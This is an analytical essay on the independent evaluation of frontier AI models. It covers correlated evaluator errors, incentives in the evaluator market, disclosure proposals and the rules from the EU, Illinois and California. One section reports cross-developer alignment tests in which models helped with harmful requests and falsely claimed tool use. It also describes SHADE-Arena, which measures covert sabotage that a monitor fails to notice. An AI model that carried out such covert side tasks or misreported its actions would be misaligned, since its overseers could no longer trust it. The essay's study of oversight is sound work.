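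The companies had not agreed in advance on what such a result should mean. Even a shared verdict that a model is dangerous would not have settled what to do, because a developer can restrict access or add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes a later case in which the company treated two new models as High for dangerous ability in both cybersecurity and biology, but still made them available in ChatGPT, including to people who don't pay.

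The range results would also have been a weak basis for a strict agreement, because developers could all accept them and still disagree about how much danger they imply. The AI Security Institute warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that completes a range can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has gained access, but it may fail against a well-protected one.

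The findings were more immediately useful to people who defend computer networks. UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep good logs, and directed them to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Organisations could follow this advice whether or not the developers agreed with each other.

### When everyone trusts a mistaken verdict

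A public report coordinates people just as effectively when the evaluator is wrong. If the report misses a dangerous ability, every developer can go ahead believing its model is safe, and may take its competitors' releases as further reassurance. If the report is a false alarm and the developers have agreed to pause over such findings, several companies stop work unnecessarily. If the developers had used separate evaluators, some would probably have acted correctly.

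A trusted verdict can also hide disagreement that would expose a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared tester is right 80% of the time about whether a group of similar models has some ability, that each developer's own team is right 70% of the time, and that there is a 50% chance the models have the ability before any testing. If one team disagrees with the tester, the tester is still more likely to be right (about 63%), so it makes sense for the team to defer.

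Now suppose that teams at four developers all disagree with the tester. If their errors are independent, the chance that the tester is wrong is about 88%. But if each team defers without sharing its doubt, nobody finds out that all four disagreed. Each team has acted sensibly on what it knew, but strong evidence against the tester's judgment has been lost. In practice, the teams' errors would probably be related, so their agreement would be weaker evidence, but it would still be worth knowing about.

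The disagreement between SecureBio and Sequitur Research over GPT-6.2 is useful because it lets OpenAI know that the question is open, although OpenAI cannot tell from the disagreement alone which evaluator is right. A system that required one official answer could have hidden that uncertainty.

Supporters of a common judgment can reply that a shared mistake is easier to correct than four separate ones, which would each have to be discovered. One person who finds a shared mistake can alert everyone. For example, Anthropic's review of its own tests exposed Irregular's fault, and Irregular then told its other customers.

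This advantage could be large. Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance per month of noticing a mistake that affects its own tests. If each has a different mistake, a mistake lasts 10 months on average, and finding all four takes about 20 months. If they share one mistake and search independently, one of them finds it after about 3 months on average, and everyone can then correct it.

This assumes that developers keep checking a tester they trust. If trust reduced each developer's chance of noticing the mistake to 1% per month, the shared mistake would last about 25 months, longer than the last of the four separate mistakes. With these numbers, the shared mistake lasts less than 10 months on average only if each developer's monthly chance of noticing it stays above about 2.6%. With a shared tester, developers could therefore check much less often and still correct mistakes faster,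 but they could not stop checking altogether.

Correcting a faulty result everywhere at once also requires the tester to know which claims relied on it and to be free to tell every developer involved. Even then, the correction can come too late if people have already downloaded a model, because the developer cannot recall it the way it could withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

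## Ways to reduce shared errors

A second evaluator can catch a trusted evaluator's mistakes, but only those the two don't share. If both run SecureBio's virology questions in UK AISI's free software with the usual token limit, the second could catch a mistake by the first evaluator's staff, but an error in the answer key or a token limit that is too low would mislead both. Even evaluators that share no material tend to miss the same hard cases, so a developer choosing a second evaluator should ask what it does differently.

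### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, with some safety filters relaxed. They published the results on the same day in August. Most of the tests concerned alignment, such as whether a model flatters users or helps them commit crimes, so the results have little bearing on claims that a model can't do something. But they are the best public record of one developer using its own methods to test another's models.

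*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic mainly used a Claude-based agent that simulated thousands of conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including some for help planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) responded that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, though a few tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered areas it had not prioritised. Anthropic therefore seems to have confirmed known problems more often than it found new ones.

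The exercise also produced new errors. Anthropic used a text-only scaffold built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often they claimed to use a tool and then ended their turn. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The scores therefore underrated OpenAI's models. Discarding reasoning between turns also lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

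OpenAI had similar trouble testing Claude. One test replayed conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did very well, which OpenAI expected because the attacks were not designed for it. Another test asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations, using tricks meant to get around its training. Claude appeared slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. After reading the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from the automatic grader, which often missed tactful refusals and missed Claude's more often.

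Two methods can also disagree when the same organisation uses both. In Anthropic's long simulated conversations, o3 often behaved as well as Claude or better. A second Anthropic tool, which made many short attempts to get harmful answers, showed no such advantage. An outside evaluator that used only the simulated conversations would have missed this disagreement.

Anthropic says that exchanges in which developers test each other's models take substantial logistical work, and expects them to remain a small part of its testing. It recommends releasing test materials openly instead, while OpenAI wants scaffolding to be more standardized. Both changes would make second opinions easier to get, but also more alike. Open release lets outsiders find faults in the tests, but a developer that runs a competitor's published test is not using an independent method.

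### What disagreements can reveal

Outside evaluators' results sometimes differ, as SecureBio's and Sequitur Research's did for GPT-6.2. They also sometimes differ from the developer's, as Irregular's did for GPT-6 Astra.

A larger collection of such cases could help estimate how much both evaluators miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two evaluators examine the same set of models, each finds 80 dangerous abilities, and 67 are on both lists. Together they have found 93. The second evaluator found 67 of the first one's 80, or about 84%. If its 80 findings are also 84% of all the dangerous abilities, there are about 95 or 96 in total, so two or three remain undiscovered.

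The method assumes that the evaluators' misses are independent. If there were 100 abilities, half easy and half hard for both evaluators, the miss rates used earlier (2% and 38%) would produce these same lists but leave about seven abilities undiscovered. The estimate is too low because both evaluators mostly find the easy abilities. Sharing more blind spots increases the agreement between their lists, which makes their testing look more thorough.

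### Checking evaluators with known answers

An organiser can test an evaluator more directly by giving it a model with a known ability and checking whether it finds that ability. The organiser repeats this with different models and abilities and counts the misses. These tests can expose weak elicitation or faulty scoring, but not a danger that everyone has overlooked, because the organiser can only include abilities it knows about.

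The table gives the estimated miss rate for three possible results, with a standard 95% interval that assumes the checks are independent.

| Known abilities tested | Missed | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |

Twenty checks can identify a very poor evaluator, but a perfect score on all 20 is still compatible with missing one ability in six.

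If two evaluators take the same checks, the organiser can also measure how far their errors overlap. Suppose each misses 15 of 100 checks, and nine of those misses are shared. If their errors were independent, they would share only about two. In this example, the second evaluator misses 60% of the cases the first missed (interval 32% to 84%), compared with 15% overall. A developer that had hired both as a safeguard would learn that the second adds much less than its overall record suggests.

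Tests of evaluators also need to include models known to lack the ability in question, because otherwise an evaluator that called every model dangerous would get a perfect score. Evaluators may work harder when they know someone is grading them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI evaluators the way forensic laboratories are tested, with the test cases hidden among routine ones where possible. They note that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators.

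The hardest problem is choosing the cases. An ability counts as established only if someone has already found it, so the checks will tend to include abilities that are easier to find, and the estimated miss rate may be too low. Organisers could reduce this bias by including abilities that the first tests missed and later ones found. For example, an evaluator could test a model that completed The Last Ones only after UK AISI raised the token limit. Preparing and securing enough suitable models would be expensive, and if a single organiser chose the cases badly, it could approve every evaluator that had the same blind spot.

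### Who chooses the evaluator

More competition among evaluators would give developers a wider choice of methods, but it would also let them look for a lenient evaluator. The effect depends on who decides which results count. Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks an ability it actually has, and three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing that ability. If any one detection is enough to refute the claim, the claim survives only 0.8% of the time. But if the developer can hire all three and publish only the most favourable result, the claim survives if at least one evaluator misses the ability. This happens about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single evaluator.

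Evidence from credit ratings suggests that adding a competing evaluator can make evaluations less reliable. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, comparing industries and years from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s in which Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

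Something else about the industries where Fitch grew could explain part of the result, because this was not a randomised experiment. Still, it is a reason not to assume that new entrants will improve quality when the company being assessed picks and pays the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues say the same incentive existed before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

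Paying evaluators differently can help. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other staff to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

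Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

If developers pay all their evaluators, every evaluator has a similar reason to be lenient, so the payment system is a shared cause of error. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that changing this system can reduce such errors. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The comparison is also weaker for AI, because a second instrument can establish the true level of pollution, while repeating an AI test with the same scaffold could reproduce the original mistake.

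Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar fund for AI. Developers would have to pay into it, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluators. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would pay for repeating evaluations, and part would help new evaluators start. The plan would need legislation. It could also increase dependence on one evaluator if the administrator chose the evaluator with the best record for every developer. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, and the administrator could also give competing developers evaluators that use different methods.

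*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests several measures that leave more of the market as it is. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. These measures would be cheaper than a central fund, but developers would still be the auditors' customers.

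New evaluators may think much like existing ones. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, that evaluators and developers' staff often have the same friends, colleagues and "schools of thought". They also report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a new evaluation practice. This adds evaluators, but if they learn the work from Anthropic, they may also learn its assumptions.

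Evaluators that no developer has chosen could bring more variety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for outside evaluators. These could encourage more researchers to test public models without an invitation, but would not give them access to models before release.

### Insurers and their shared disaster models

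Insurers face a similar problem because most buy their computer models of hurricane and earthquake losses from the same few companies. If a widely used model underestimates some kind of disaster, many insurers can charge too little to cover it and run short of money at the same time. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied this risk with the insurer Amlin and others in *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015). Their working group also worried that staff would come to rely on the models instead of their own judgment.

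In *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2022), Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer simulated insurance markets with different numbers of risk models. Markets with too few models had more defaults and lower profits. The result depends on the models making different mistakes, which the simulation assumes. Someone would have to show that AI evaluators also make different mistakes, for example by testing them on cases where the correct answer is known.

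Heinrich and colleagues attribute part of the concentration to European rules that require insurers to use certified models, which only a few firms supply. AI regulators could make the same mistake. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to define approved testing methods, and would require evaluators to use validated methods once these exist. This would probably reduce careless errors, but if a field has only one validated method, every evaluator will miss whatever that method misses. A regulator could instead require a certain accuracy on known cases and let evaluators choose their methods, or pay to validate a second method before making the first compulsory.

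### What a safety case should disclose

A safety case could at least tell readers which evidence the developer shares with competitors. The published formats don't ask for this, so the following list is a proposal:

| What the developer would state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the tasks, answer key and pass mark, and who ran the test | Two evaluators may be using one organisation's material |
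| The versions of the test and scaffold, and the limits on tokens and time | People can find the affected claims when someone discovers a fault |
| Which competitors' claims use the same material, as far as the evaluator may disclose it | Agreement between those claims is weaker evidence |
| Every outside evaluator that tested the model, including those whose results are unpublished | Developers cannot hide unfavourable results |
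| Any comparison with another company's model | An error about that model can carry over |
| Whether the conclusion would still hold without the shared evidence | Readers can see how much depends on it |

The last item would often be the most useful. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology could still be justified without SecureBio's evidence, but a claim that a weaker model is below High might not be.

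Developers should disclose comparisons with competitors because several build them into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let industry standards weaken over time. Such comparisons could also spread mistakes. If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability in one company's model, a second company can truthfully say its own model is no worse and still be wrong about the danger.

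Disclosure would cost little compared with new tests, but it would not make any test more accurate. Developers may object to revealing their suppliers, and attackers could learn which methods evaluators rely on. A developer could give a regulator the full details and publish only the evaluator's name, the general type of test and the answer to the last question. It would need the evaluator's help to list competitors' dependencies, because only the evaluator knows all its clients.

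### How a fault should reach other clients

The evaluator is well placed to keep a register of which tests support which clients' claims. When someone finds a fault in a test, the evaluator would notify every affected client at the same time. Each client would then mark the claim as under review and either rerun the test or explain why the fault could not have changed the result. The evaluator would also warn other organisations that use its tasks or software.

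A public notice should follow by a fixed deadline, naming the faulty test and giving the dates it was in use. It need not name the clients. A second notice would report whether any scores had changed. After Irregular's fault, each company decided for itself what to tell the public and when, a discretion that a fixed procedure would have limited.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit report state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that those conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, if a report assumed that a test environment had no internet access, finding an open connection would suspend every conclusion that relied on that assumption. Evaluators would have to limit this rule to serious faults, since developers would otherwise spend much of their time reviewing harmless ones.

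Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would receive the full report on every company, so it could notice when one fault affected several of them. It would also see confidential material from the whole industry, so its own security would be important. Under the plan, anonymous findings about recurring failures would go to standards bodies and policymakers. The plan would be more useful for reducing shared errors if the oversight body also had to warn an evaluator's other clients directly.

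### What current rules require

The new rules are mostly meant to make evaluators independent of developers. The table lists the rules' main requirements and how each could affect errors shared between evaluators.

| Rule or standard | What it requires | Effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Tests by qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exemptions | Adds an outside check, but developers can choose the same evaluator |
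| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit from 2028 for large developers | May reveal shared evaluators through public reports |
| California SB 813 | Expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluators that seek state recognition | Documented methods could make overlap easier to find |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | Could help map overlap if the register lists clients and methods |
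| AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency | Aimed at the developer's influence over an evaluator |
| Embedded assessments (voluntary) | Employee-like access, on terms agreed with the developer | Reduces reliance on the developer's own account |

The European code is voluntary. Its chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, call it a tool for complying with part of the EU's AI Act. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the code's two exemptions from external evaluation. One applies when a developer cannot find a suitable evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can remove a check. The other applies when a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. This avoids repeating work on nearly identical models, but if the first evaluation missed a problem,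 the same problem can go undetected in the second model without a new outside test.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that developers will often need to use at least the state of the art, which also pushes them towards similar methods. This should eliminate many weak tests, but developers would then share any blind spot in the best available method.

Illinois is stricter because its rule is law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must be independent, be suitably experienced and have access to all the material they need. But the developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Charnock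 and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit "of compliance", so an auditor might confirm that a developer had run the tests it promised without finding out whether those tests miss dangerous abilities.

The Illinois law also has a disclosure rule that could expose some overlap. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that large developers must state how much outside evaluators contributed to their assessments of catastrophic risk. If developers name the evaluators, readers can see which companies share them. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on publishing audit results. Neither these summaries nor the law firms' accounts mention a duty to use different evaluators than competitors do, or to warn an auditor's other clients about a fault.

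California's SB 813 sets conditions for becoming a recognised evaluator, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require any developer to hire one. Connecticut's pilot programme can approve up to five evaluators, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a good reason to take part but could also concentrate demand on those few evaluators.

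A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license evaluators of the most capable models. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would leave licensing to the Commerce Department and have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards. CAISI already tests models from five developers. If licensed evaluators adopted its methods, an evaluator checking a CAISI test could repeat CAISI's mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that decides who may evaluate should not run evaluations itself, though their concern is conflicts of interest rather than shared errors.

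Embedded assessments mainly address outsiders' dependence on what the developer chooses to show, rather than shared errors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which would also relieve the time pressure that leads evaluators to reuse familiar methods. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of the text. They also suggest using several evaluation organisations where necessary, but only to cover all the expertise needed. If METR and another organisation examined different areas, neither would catch the other's mistakes.

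For each serious risk, lawmakers could require at least one test whose tasks, scaffold and scoring differ from those used for competitors' models, so that developers depend less on the same tests. A regulator or the evaluators would have to check that the tests differ, since developers cannot see all of their competitors' tests.
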